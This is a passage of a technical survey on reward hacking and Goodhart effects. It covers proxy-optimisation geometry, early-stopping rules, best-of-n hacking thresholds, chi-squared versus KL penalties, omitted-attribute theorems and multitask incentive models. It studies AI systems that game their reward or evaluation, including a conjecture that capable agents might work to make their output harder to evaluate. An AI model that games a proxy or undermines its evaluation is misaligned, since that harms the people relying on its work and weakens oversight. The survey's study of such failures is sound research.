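The argument about short programs is informal and depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the player's ideal city has the shortest description. The scale also makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which is expected in realistic cases but not proved in general.

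The definition does not involve a proxy. An agent can reach a catastrophic value through incompetence, and an agent that games its reward can stay above the baseline value. The definition therefore measures how much harm an agent does, whereas the one by Laidlaw and colleagues ties the harm to a proxy that once looked sound. Someone could combine the two definitions by using the value obtained without the agent as the threshold and keeping a reference policy only for the correlation. Theorem 5.1 would then not be enough to rule out gaming, because it guarantees a gain over the reference policy, which may itself be worse than no agent.

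## Proofs about how far a proxy can be optimised before it fails

The guarantees in the last section compare a finished policy with a reference policy, but they give little information about the path between the two. Along that path, the true return often rises and then falls as optimisation pressure increases. This is called the Goodhart effect, and a designer who knew where the fall begins could stop optimising there.

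### Why the true return turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the effect with the geometry of visit counts. Policies are again points and rewards are directions. The points fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, whose corners are deterministic policies. Steepest ascent moves the visit counts in whichever available direction raises the proxy return fastest. In the interior, this is the proxy's own direction. When it meets a face, it can't continue that way, so it follows the face in the direction closest to the proxy's. It may follow several more faces before it reaches the highest proxy return.

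An agent chooses once between three actions, a, b and c, with proxy rewards of 1, 2 and −3 and true rewards of 2, −1 and −1. The visit counts are the action probabilities, which add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). From equal probabilities, steepest ascent changes them in the proportions 1 : 2 : −3 until the probability of c reaches 0. Then it can only move along the edge between a and b, and it shifts probability from a to b because b has the higher proxy reward. The last column shows a different true reward, used later.

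| Point on the path | Probabilities of a, b, c | Proxy return | True return (2, −1, −1) | Alternative true return (0, 1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn | 4/9, 5/9, 0 | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| End | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The true return rises on the first stretch because the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. It can fall after the turn only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. Here these angles are 71 and 11 degrees. The true reward must also lie on the same side of the proxy as the perpendicular. The alternative true reward is 19 degrees from the proxy but on the other side, so its return keeps rising. Under steepest ascent, each new face turns the path further from the proxy, so the risk of a fall grows during training.

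Real training only roughly follows this path. One way Karwowski and colleagues vary the optimisation pressure in their experiments is to add a bonus for randomness and gradually shrink it. In the triangle, this makes each action's probability proportional to e^(k × proxy reward), where k grows as the bonus shrinks. The path then cuts the corner, and the true return peaks at 0.13 instead of 0.33 before falling to −1.

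### The angle between two rewards

The angle between two raw lists of rewards can be misleading. Adding 100 to every reward in the example doesn't change the ranking of policies, but the lists become (101, 102, 97) and (102, 99, 99), which are only about 1 degree apart. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both rewards onto the directions in which the visit counts of policies can differ, and measure the angle between the results. The projection removes anything that adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the projected angle is 71 degrees with or without the extra 100.

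A projected angle of zero means the two rewards order all policies the same way. One projection is a positive multiple of the other, so the difference between any two policies' returns has the same sign under both rewards. If the angle isn't zero, it measures the width of the wedges from the proof of Theorem 1.

The projected angle belongs to a family of distances defined in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). *STARC* explains that the plain distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to how much they differ, because even a reward and its negation are close together if both are tiny. A STARC distance therefore removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution, rescales what remains to a standard length, and then measures the distance between the results.

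They prove that such a distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case damage. Suppose an agent moves from one policy to another that scores at least as high on the proxy. The largest possible loss in true return, as a share of the whole range of true returns, is between L and U times the distance, where L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment.

For a projected angle θ of up to 90 degrees, we can derive a value of U. A move that doesn't lower the proxy return can lower the true return by at most the product of sin θ, the length of the move and the length of the projected true reward. No move is longer than the polytope's diameter, and the range of true returns is at least the polytope's narrowest width times the length of the projected true reward. The lost share is therefore at most sin θ times the diameter divided by the narrowest width.

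In the triangle, the ratio of diameter to width is 1.15, so an angle of 5 degrees can cause a loss of at most 10 percent of the range. If an agent can hardly ever reach some of the states, the polytope is nearly flat in some directions and the ratio is very large, so the same angle could cause a loss of nearly the whole range.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also tested their distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small environments. One STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier distance that doesn't take the environment into account. In larger environments, the distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, the distance between a reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart.

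### Stopping before the fall

Suppose a designer knows that the true reward is within a projected angle θ of the proxy, but not in which direction. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. The step lowers the true return only if its angle with the true reward exceeds 90 degrees. So the step cannot lower the true return if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, but if the sum is larger, the step lowers the return under at least one of the possible true rewards.

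The designer can find φ without knowing the true reward. The gain in proxy return divided by the distance that the visit counts move is ‖R₁‖ cos φ, where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the projected proxy. Since φ ≤ 90° − θ means the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ, training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < ‖R₁‖ sin θ.

The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but its theorem is correct. Under steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. If a steeper direction became available later, convexity would have let the agent move toward the same point earlier. So once a step fails the test, every later step fails too.

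In the triangle, the gain per unit of distance is 3.74 before the turn and 0.71 after it. The rule stops at the turn for any θ above 11 degrees. If the true reward is (2, −1, −1), stopping there gives a return of 0.33, and continuing would lower it to −1. If the true reward is (0, 1, −1) and the designer correctly assumes θ = 19 degrees, the rule still stops at the turn, with a return of 0.56, although continuing would raise it to 1.

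Karwowski and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the gap between the best possible true return and the one obtained. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the bound is the polytope's diameter minus cos θ times the distance from the starting point. The bound holds up to the first turn, because moving straight along the proxy gains cos θ of true return per unit of distance. It can fail afterwards, because a stretch at angle φ to the proxy has a guaranteed gain of only cos(φ + θ) per unit of distance. At the end of the path in the triangle, for example, the regret is 1.22, but the formula gives 1.15.

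In their simulations, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true return, but it also lost 10 to 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Only about a fifth of their runs showed a Goodhart effect, so most of this loss came from runs in which true return would not have fallen. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Instead of stopping along one path, a designer can also search all policies for the one with the best worst case. According to their Proposition 4, this policy maximises the part of its visit counts that lies along the proxy minus tan θ times the part perpendicular to the proxy. The worst-case formula of Liu and colleagues in the last section has the same form, with the correlation r in place of cos θ, but they measure movement from the reference policy and give more weight to changes in behaviour that is rare under that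 policy.

### Choosing the best of n responses

Language model developers can increase optimisation pressure without training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) ask how large n should be. They define the hacking threshold as the value of n, or of a similar parameter, beyond which the true return falls while the proxy return and the KL divergence from the original model keep rising.

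Their analysis replaces each proxy score with its rank u, the share of the model's responses that score lower. A single response has a rank that is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·u^(n−1). If r(u) is the average true reward of responses at rank u, the true return is

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, integrated from 0 to 1.

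For example, suppose the true reward equals the rank, except that the top 5 percent of responses are worthless exploits. Then f(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1), which is 0.45 for one response, 0.62 for four, 0.39 for sixteen and 0.04 for sixty-four. The best n is four. If exploits make up a share q of the responses, the best n is roughly 1/√q, so making exploits a hundred times rarer increases the best n only about tenfold.

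Khalaf and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, for any bounded true reward, f has at most one turning point if the policies form a one-parameter family that meets two conditions. First, when the parameter is raised, the ratio of new to old probability must increase with rank, which favours higher ranks. Second, the rate of change of the log-probability with respect to the parameter must also increase with rank. Best-of-n and the optimal policy under a weakening KL penalty both meet these conditions.

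As printed, the theorem is false. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.6 and for ranks above 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. The true return is 0.11 for n = 1, 0.13 for n = 2, 0.09 for n = 7 and 0.63 for n = 100. The return rises, falls and then rises again, so a designer who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the available reward. The proof relies on a theorem that, as n varies, the average of a fixed function over ranks changes sign no more often than the function itself does, but the function in the proof changes with n.

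The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if r(u) has a single peak. For any constant c, r(u) − c then goes from negative to positive and back at most once. The theorem about averages implies the same for f(n) − c, so f can't have two peaks.

Whether the true return peaks depends on the correlation between true reward and rank, and on the slope of r(u) at the highest ranks. Going from one response to two changes the true return by exactly twice the covariance between true reward and rank, so a second response helps if they are positively correlated. For very large n, only the highest ranks matter. If the correlation is positive but r(u) declines near the top, the true return must rise at first and eventually fall. If r(u) rises all the way, more samples always help. Corollary 3 of the paper uses the slope of r(u) at the lowest ranks instead of the correlation, which can give the wrong answer.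 For r(u) = 0.05 − u + 5u², it predicts an initial fall, but f rises for every n.

To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues set the derivative of f to zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. They suggest taking the true scores from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use, though errors in that model can then make the threshold wrong. A designer could also use the same sample to estimate f(n) directly for each n and pick the n with the highest value, which works even if f has more than one peak.

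### Low average error, large loss

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can be unsafe to optimise even when its error is low on responses like those it learned from, which are the ones developers usually test it on. The paper measures a reward model's error by ε², the mean squared difference between its reward and the true reward on the reference policy's responses to a prompt.

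Suppose three quarters of a language model's responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 0, and the rest are good, with a true reward of 0.1. About once in a million attempts, it writes an exploit instead. The reward model gives the exploit a score of 1, although its true reward is 0, and scores every other response correctly. Then ε² is one in a million and ε is 0.001, so the reward model looks almost perfect. The table shows the results of optimising it in different ways.

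| Method | Good responses | Exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 25% | 0.0001% |
| Best of 20 | 99.7% | 0.002% |
| Best of 1 million | 37% | 63% |
| Optimisation without limits | 0% | 100% |
| KL penalty, at its best strength | 48% | 5% |
| Chi-squared penalty, strength 0.0005 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A reward model with a low average error can still make large errors on rare responses. If responses with a total probability of 1/n have errors of size δ, they add only δ²/n to the mean squared error, so δ can be as large as √n · ε when the mean squared error is ε². Best-of-n draws at least one such response about 63 percent of the time, and picks it if the reward model overrates it enough. The loss can therefore grow in proportion to √n until it reaches the limits of the reward scale. It can't grow faster, because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so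 the mean squared error on the chosen responses is at most nε².

Small values of n have the opposite problem, which is that good responses may not turn up. Huang and colleagues describe this with a coverage number, C, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of a good policy from the reference policy. For a policy that gives only good responses in the example, C is 4. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

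C/n + √n · ε.

The n that balances the two terms is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then proportional to ε^(2/3). Best-of-n provably can't do better in general. In the worst case, making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller makes the regret only 100 times smaller. If the good policy makes no single response much more likely than the reference policy does, the guarantee improves to a regret nearly proportional to ε.

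For any method that uses only the reference policy and the reward model, there is a case where the regret is at least ¼ · √C · ε, provided that C is at least 16. With ε = 0.001 and C = 10,000, this lower bound is 0.025.

### When regularisation helps

A chi-squared penalty achieves the best possible rate, √C · ε, up to constants. If β is the strength of the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if this is negative, where λ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With a KL penalty, the factor is proportional to e^(score/β). *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) treats it as an advantage of regularisation that good policies stay within a bounded ratio of the reference policy. But under a KL penalty, this bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, so it may give no real protection.

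This is why the KL penalty does badly in the table. It needs a β of about 0.09 to favour scores of 0.1 over scores of 0, but this makes the exploit, which scores 1, tens of thousands of times more likely. With a weaker penalty, the policy mostly produces the exploit, and with a stronger one, it stays too close to the reference policy. According to Huang and colleagues, a KL penalty can fail to achieve the best rate at any strength. The chi-squared penalty raises probabilities only in proportion to how far the score exceeds λ, so any β between 0.0001 and 0.025 gives at least 99 percent good responses in this example. For this penalty, the table uses a β of ε/√C, which their theorem suggests if we ignore constants.

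Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws many responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that approximates the chi-squared policy. With β fixed, drawing more samples only improves the approximation, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. The KL penalty was still the most popular choice as of 2026, according to a revised text of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

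Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it with more weight on training responses that the new policy is more likely to write, which improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't correct errors on responses that are missing from the data, and a data set of normal size would almost certainly not contain a one-in-a-million exploit. The prompts may change as well as the responses, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) models both kinds of change.

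### What the designer has to know

All these methods require some knowledge of how the proxy relates to the true reward.

| Method | What the designer must know | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping (Karwowski and colleagues) | A limit on the projected angle, and the visit counts during training | No training step lowers the true return |
| Hacking threshold (Khalaf and colleagues) | True scores for a sample of responses, including some at the highest ranks | The best n, if r(u) has a single peak |
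| Chi-squared penalty (Huang and colleagues) | The mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and the coverage of a good policy | A limit on regret |

Labelled samples are the obvious source of this knowledge, but they can miss the errors that matter. If the designer in the last example has people score 10,000 responses, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them is the exploit. In that case the reward model appears perfect, r(u) appears to keep rising up to the highest u, and the sample gives no reason to limit n.

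The chi-squared penalty handles this problem better because the designer can allow for errors that the sample missed. If a sample of 10,000 responses contains no errors, the designer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 responses have errors. If no error is larger than 1, ε is at most 0.017. The suggested β rises to about 0.009, and the policy still gives good responses more than 99.9 percent of the time.

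The projected angle is harder to estimate from such samples because it doesn't weight behaviour by how often the reference policy shows it. An error on a response the model almost never writes can widen the angle as much as an error on a common one. The lack of weighting makes the stopping rule valid for policies far from the reference policy, but it also means that 10,000 ordinary responses contain almost no information about whether the assumed limit on the angle is correct. If the limit is too low, the true return can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

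## Proofs about what the proxy leaves out

The methods in the last section need a number for the proxy's error, such as an angle or a mean squared error. Designers often know only that the proxy leaves out things they care about. A video site, for example, can count clicks much more easily than it can measure whether its users are better off. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) find that such an omission can make optimisation harmful, depending on whether the things in the proxy compete for resources with the things outside it.

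### Two goods and one budget

Suppose an agent divides 10 units of a resource between two goods, with x units for the first and y for the second. The true reward is √x + √y, so each extra unit given to a good adds less than the one before. The proxy is √x, which matches the first good's contribution exactly and leaves out the second's.

| Split (x, y) | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
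| (1, 9) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (3, 7) | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| (5, 5) | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Starting from (1, 9), the agent at first helps the designer by moving units from the second good to the first, because the scarcer good is worth more at the margin. After (5, 5), every move loses more than it gains, and after (9, 1) the designer would have been better off without the agent. The proxy rises throughout because it includes the first good's gains but not the second good's losses. This Goodhart effect occurs without noise or behaviour that the reward model has never seen.

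### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world by a list of L attributes. They assume the following:

- The true reward (they call it utility) is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises strictly with every attribute. In the example, C is x + y − 10.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
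- The proxy is continuous, depends on fewer than L attributes, and rises strictly with each of those.
- The agent moves continuously through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as close as we like to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit.

Their Theorem 1 states that *if the state settles down to some point, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value there.* To see why, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly makes C smaller, which frees some of the shared resource. The agent can use this to raise an attribute in the proxy, and so the proxy itself, which means the state hasn't settled yet.

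Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this end state "may not even be suboptimal". If the true reward were 2x + y, a unit of the first good would always be worth two of the second, and (10, 0) would be the best split.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome is arbitrarily bad. For every u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a true reward of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded), even when the attributes' lowest values are ignored. This means that a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any u and any incomplete proxy, the true reward eventually falls below u, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

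The proof extends the same exchange argument. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy reward in the set. From that state, the agent can raise the proxy reward by lowering an omitted attribute. The highest proxy rewards therefore lie outside the set, and an agent that keeps optimising has to leave it.

With the square roots, the damage is limited, because neither good can fall below zero and every way of spending all 10 units is worth at least 3.16. The damage has no limit if the true reward is instead −e^(−x) − e^(−y) and y can go negative, like a bank balance. The true reward then falls from −0.01 at (5, 5) to −1 at (10, 0), −148 at (15, −5) and about −22,000 at (20, −10).

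Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also claim the converse, that overoptimisation is guaranteed only if the compactness condition holds. Their proof of the converse has a gap. They define a proxy on a sequence of points, then extend it to all other states using a theorem that guarantees the extended proxy is continuous, but not that it increases with every attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. They say that this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it allows only a limited loss. An agent that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true reward of 16, and maximises the sum of the first two attributes ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), with a true reward of 14.1. It has no reason to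 push diversity below zero, because the square of a negative number is positive and would count towards the limit of 100. The constraint function C is therefore not increasing for negative values, although the theorem requires it to be.

### When attributes do not compete

Suppose each good has its own budget of 10 units, so the constraint function is C = max(x, y) − 10, which does not strictly increase with every attribute. At (10, 9), lowering y leaves C unchanged and doesn't allow more x, so the exchange in the proof is impossible. An agent that maximises √x can stop there, with a true reward of 6.16. The proxy still gives the agent no reason to preserve the second good, but the agent no longer gains by reducing it.

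A referee for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, complained that the results depend heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and that the paper hardly discusses them. The criticism is fair, because a strictly increasing C lets the agent trade any attribute for any other in every state. Time, money and computing power often create such trade-offs, but a designer can't assume that every omitted value is connected to every rewarded one.

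A proxy can also produce this result without omitting any attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true reward. It then proves that if the feasible set is bounded, then for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that rises with every attribute has its maximum at exactly that state.

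In the two-goods example, every split that uses all 10 units is such a state. The proxy 2x + y gives weight to both goods, but it is highest at (10, 0), where the true reward is 3.16. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It maximises its reward by giving up satisfaction completely. They stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

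### Freezing attributes or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. For both, they keep the compactness condition and assume that the true reward is smooth and concave and that C is smooth and convex.

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing the omitted attributes. The designer then uses as the proxy the true reward with those attributes fixed at their current values. This proxy equals the true reward in every state the agent is allowed to reach, so raising the proxy also raises the true reward.

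This prevents harm but may not do much good. At (1, 9) the agent has already used all 10 units, so freezing the second good leaves no room for more of the first. The agent can improve things only if some of the resource is unused or if the proxy covers at least two attributes that the agent can trade against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also admit that it is hard to make an agent preserve a large and unknown set of attributes. Another NeurIPS referee objected that freezing suits only a world in which nothing else changes, since an agent would have to keep cutting back a growing tree if the tree's height weren't in the proxy.

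The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, a human looks at the state and either gives the agent a new proxy or switches it off. This doesn't help with an agent that wastes resources, because the agent might raise a rewarded attribute slightly and destroy a vast amount of an omitted one before the human can react. In the worst case, the human's best choice is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers omitted attributes only as much as raising the proxy requires.

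The human then rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in true reward per unit of resource. According to Theorem 3, any efficient increase in the proxy also increases the true reward as long as the state stays close enough to where it was when the human chose the proxy. The agent must move slowly enough for the human to update the proxy before the state leaves this neighbourhood, and it must not interfere with the updates.

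At (1, 9), the sensitivities of the two goods are 0.50 and 0.17, so the human rewards the first good. The sensitivities become equal at (5, 5), the best possible split, and the human stops the agent there. With three goods, updating can get stuck. Suppose the true reward is the sum of three square roots, the proxy can cover only one good, and the split is (1, 1, 8). Two goods tie for the highest sensitivity, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the true reward could rise from 4.83 to 5.48.

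Combining the remedies solves this problem if the proxy can cover two attributes. The human rewards the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest. In the example, the agent first moves to (4.5, 1, 4.5), which raises the true reward to 5.24, and repeated updates then bring the agent to the optimum.

The referee who raised the growing tree also pointed out that calculating sensitivities requires knowing the true reward and C, and a designer who knew the true reward could use it directly. The remedy needs a little less than this, because the human only has to know which attributes matter most at the moment and how to reward those. That is still a lot to know, since the human in the model knows all the attributes and just can't communicate them all at once, whereas real designers may overlook an attribute until it has already collapsed.

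A cruder option is to limit how far the agent can go. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures, in bits, how much information a proxy conveys about the true reward. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless this number is astronomically large. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the present state, however small the number is. In the two-goods example, any stopping point between (1, 9) and (9, 1) is better than the start, but a designer who sees only the proxy can't tell where (9, 1) is.

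### The economists' multitask model

Economists analysed the same problem in human work decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which standardised tests don't measure.

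In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the employer can measure, and higher-order thinking, which the employer can't. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on each. Let d be the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If the measurement is exact and the teacher does some of both, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is

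B₁ − d · B₂.

Holmstrom and Milgrom write d as C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort. Noisy measurement shrinks the bonus if the teacher dislikes risk. Suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1. If each unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking (d = 0.5), the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is zero. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, so that d is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, more than basic skills are worth by themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this last case because all its attributes compete with one another.

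Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose job is worthless without some unmeasured work, such as attention to detail. They prove that the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it among tasks as the employer asks. An agent that learns only from reward has no such default, so designers can't copy the fixed wage directly. It may be easier to copy another recommendation and put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that they don't compete for the same worker's attention.

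### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They claim that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover, and that this follows from axioms no alignment researcher should deny:

1. The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
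2. The evaluation reduces these to K dimensions, with K smaller than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. With T tools that the agent can combine, N is at least T + α · T(T − 1)/2, where α is a positive constant, the share of pairs of tools that interact.

For the proof, Wang and Huang also assume that the agent acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. If a dimension has weight w in the true reward and r in the evaluation, its weight for the agent is λr + (1 − λ)w when the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)w otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the true objective absorbed in training, drives the agent. More effort on a dimension raises its quality, but at a diminishing rate.

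To apply this to the two goods, we assume the evaluation covers only the first and every w and r is 1. With λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, it chooses the split (8, 2), and the true reward is 4.24. With λ = 0.9, it chooses about (9.9, 0.1) and the true reward is 3.46. As λ approaches 1, the split approaches (10, 0), the outcome in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

Wang and Huang prove in Proposition 1 that the agent puts less effort into every dimension the evaluation doesn't cover than would maximize the true reward, so the true reward is lower than it could be. The agent spreads its effort so that one more unit would bring it the same weighted gain on every dimension. Relative to the true weights, it undervalues the uncovered dimensions most. If one of them received its optimal effort, every covered dimension would receive more than its optimal effort, and the total would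 exceed the budget.

The proposition holds if every dimension receives some effort and the evaluation covers at least one. Otherwise it can fail. For example, if one covered dimension is so valuable that all effort should go there, the agent may put all its effort there too, and no value is lost.

Axiom 2 is harder to defend as Wang and Huang use it. They argue that a finite evaluation can't capture all of quality, then assume the agent gets no evaluation reward for N − K of the dimensions. That assumption doesn't follow. A score of √x + √y is a single number, so K is 1 and N is 2, but an agent that maximises it chooses (5, 5), the best split. Wang and Huang reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. But one direction is enough if it is the right one, and every reward function provides just one number. The result therefore depends on the empirical claim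 that real evaluations ignore some of what matters, which is plausible but not self-evident.

Wang and Huang's model also differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's in that it takes the evaluation weights as given, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer chooses the bonus with the distortion in mind. If the designer in Wang and Huang's model set every r to zero, the agent's weights would all be (1 − λ)w and it would choose the best allocation. This corresponds to the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It works only because Wang and Huang assume that the agent already cares about the true objective, and in practice evaluation is part of how an agent comes to care about it.

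Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, also studies an agent that values both its firm's profit and a proxy score. As agents divert computing capacity to the score, output and profits fall and firms want less labour. The model holds the supply of labour fixed, so wages fall instead of employment. Cheaper labour raises the profit from an extra unit of useful AI work, which discourages further diversion. But if diversion also raises the risk of a loss shared by the whole economy, useful work becomes less attractive and this restraint weakens. The same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

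Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", the agent's weight on a dimension divided by its true weight, to predict which dimensions will get too much effort. They claim that, if quality rises with effort in the same way on every dimension, a covered dimension gets too much exactly when its index is above 1. This is false, because effort depends on how the indices compare with each other. A counterexample has three dimensions with true weights of 1, square-root returns, λ = 0.5, and evaluation weights of 2, 5 and 0. The indices are then 1.5, 3 and 0.5, and the agent gives the dimensions 20, 78 and 2 percent of its effort. The first dimension has an index well above 1 but gets less than the one-third of the effort it should have.

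### Does gaming get worse with more tools?

In Proposition 2, Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that tools make gaming worse. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and each interacting pair adds another, since an agent can use two tools correctly but combine them badly. The number of dimensions therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of dimensions it covers must tend towards zero. Suppose a tenth of all pairs interact and developers can evaluate five dimensions per tool. With 100 tools, they cover at most 84 percent of the dimensions, and with 1,000 tools, at most 10 percent.

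The calculation is right, but it depends on α staying constant. If each tool interacts with at most five others, however many tools there are, the number of dimensions can grow in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows in the same proportion can keep up. Coverage also gives trivial and vital dimensions equal weight. Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality.

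They then conclude, citing Proposition 1, that the distortion must grow as coverage falls. But Proposition 1 compares the agent's allocation with the best one at a fixed level of coverage, and does not show that the gap widens as coverage falls. The table shows the share of true reward lost when all dimensions are equally important, returns follow a square root and λ is 0.5. In the middle column, each covered dimension has an evaluation weight of 1. In the last column, the evaluation weights add up to N, so each covered dimension counts more when the evaluation covers fewer of them.

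| Coverage | Loss with a fixed weight per covered dimension | Loss with a fixed total weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If each dimension has a fixed weight, the loss almost disappears at low coverage, because the evaluation has little influence and the agent mostly follows the true objective. If the total weight is fixed instead, Wang and Huang's conclusion holds. A fixed total is probably closer to real training, where developers optimise the score just as hard whatever it covers, but it is an extra assumption that the proposition doesn't include. Wang and Huang suggest a useful experiment, which is to give the same model more and more tools and measure its quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out.

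Everything so far assumes that the agent can't affect the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They argue that a larger budget lowers the value of additional honest work while the benefit of weakening the evaluation grows, until weakening it is worth more than the honest work. They also conjecture that a more capable agent could then leave its designers worse off. They haven't proved either conjecture, partly because they haven't shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability. They also assume that more capable agents never become easier to evaluate, which may be wrong for some tasks, since a capable agent can supply a proof that a computer can check.

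## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The proofs establish that optimising a proxy can do harm, but not how often it does in practice or how much. Experimenters study this in simulations where they write both the proxy and the true reward. They train an agent on the proxy alone and measure how much true reward it earns. Many also train a second agent on the true reward, to see how much of a bad result comes from the proxy and how much from weak learning. Leike and colleagues' gridworlds of 2017 were small examples of this design, and larger ones appeared from 2022 onwards.

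### Nine proxies in four simulations

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulation, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

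They wrote nine proxies for these tasks and sorted them into three types:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy covers the same things as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong.
- **Ontological.** The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time.
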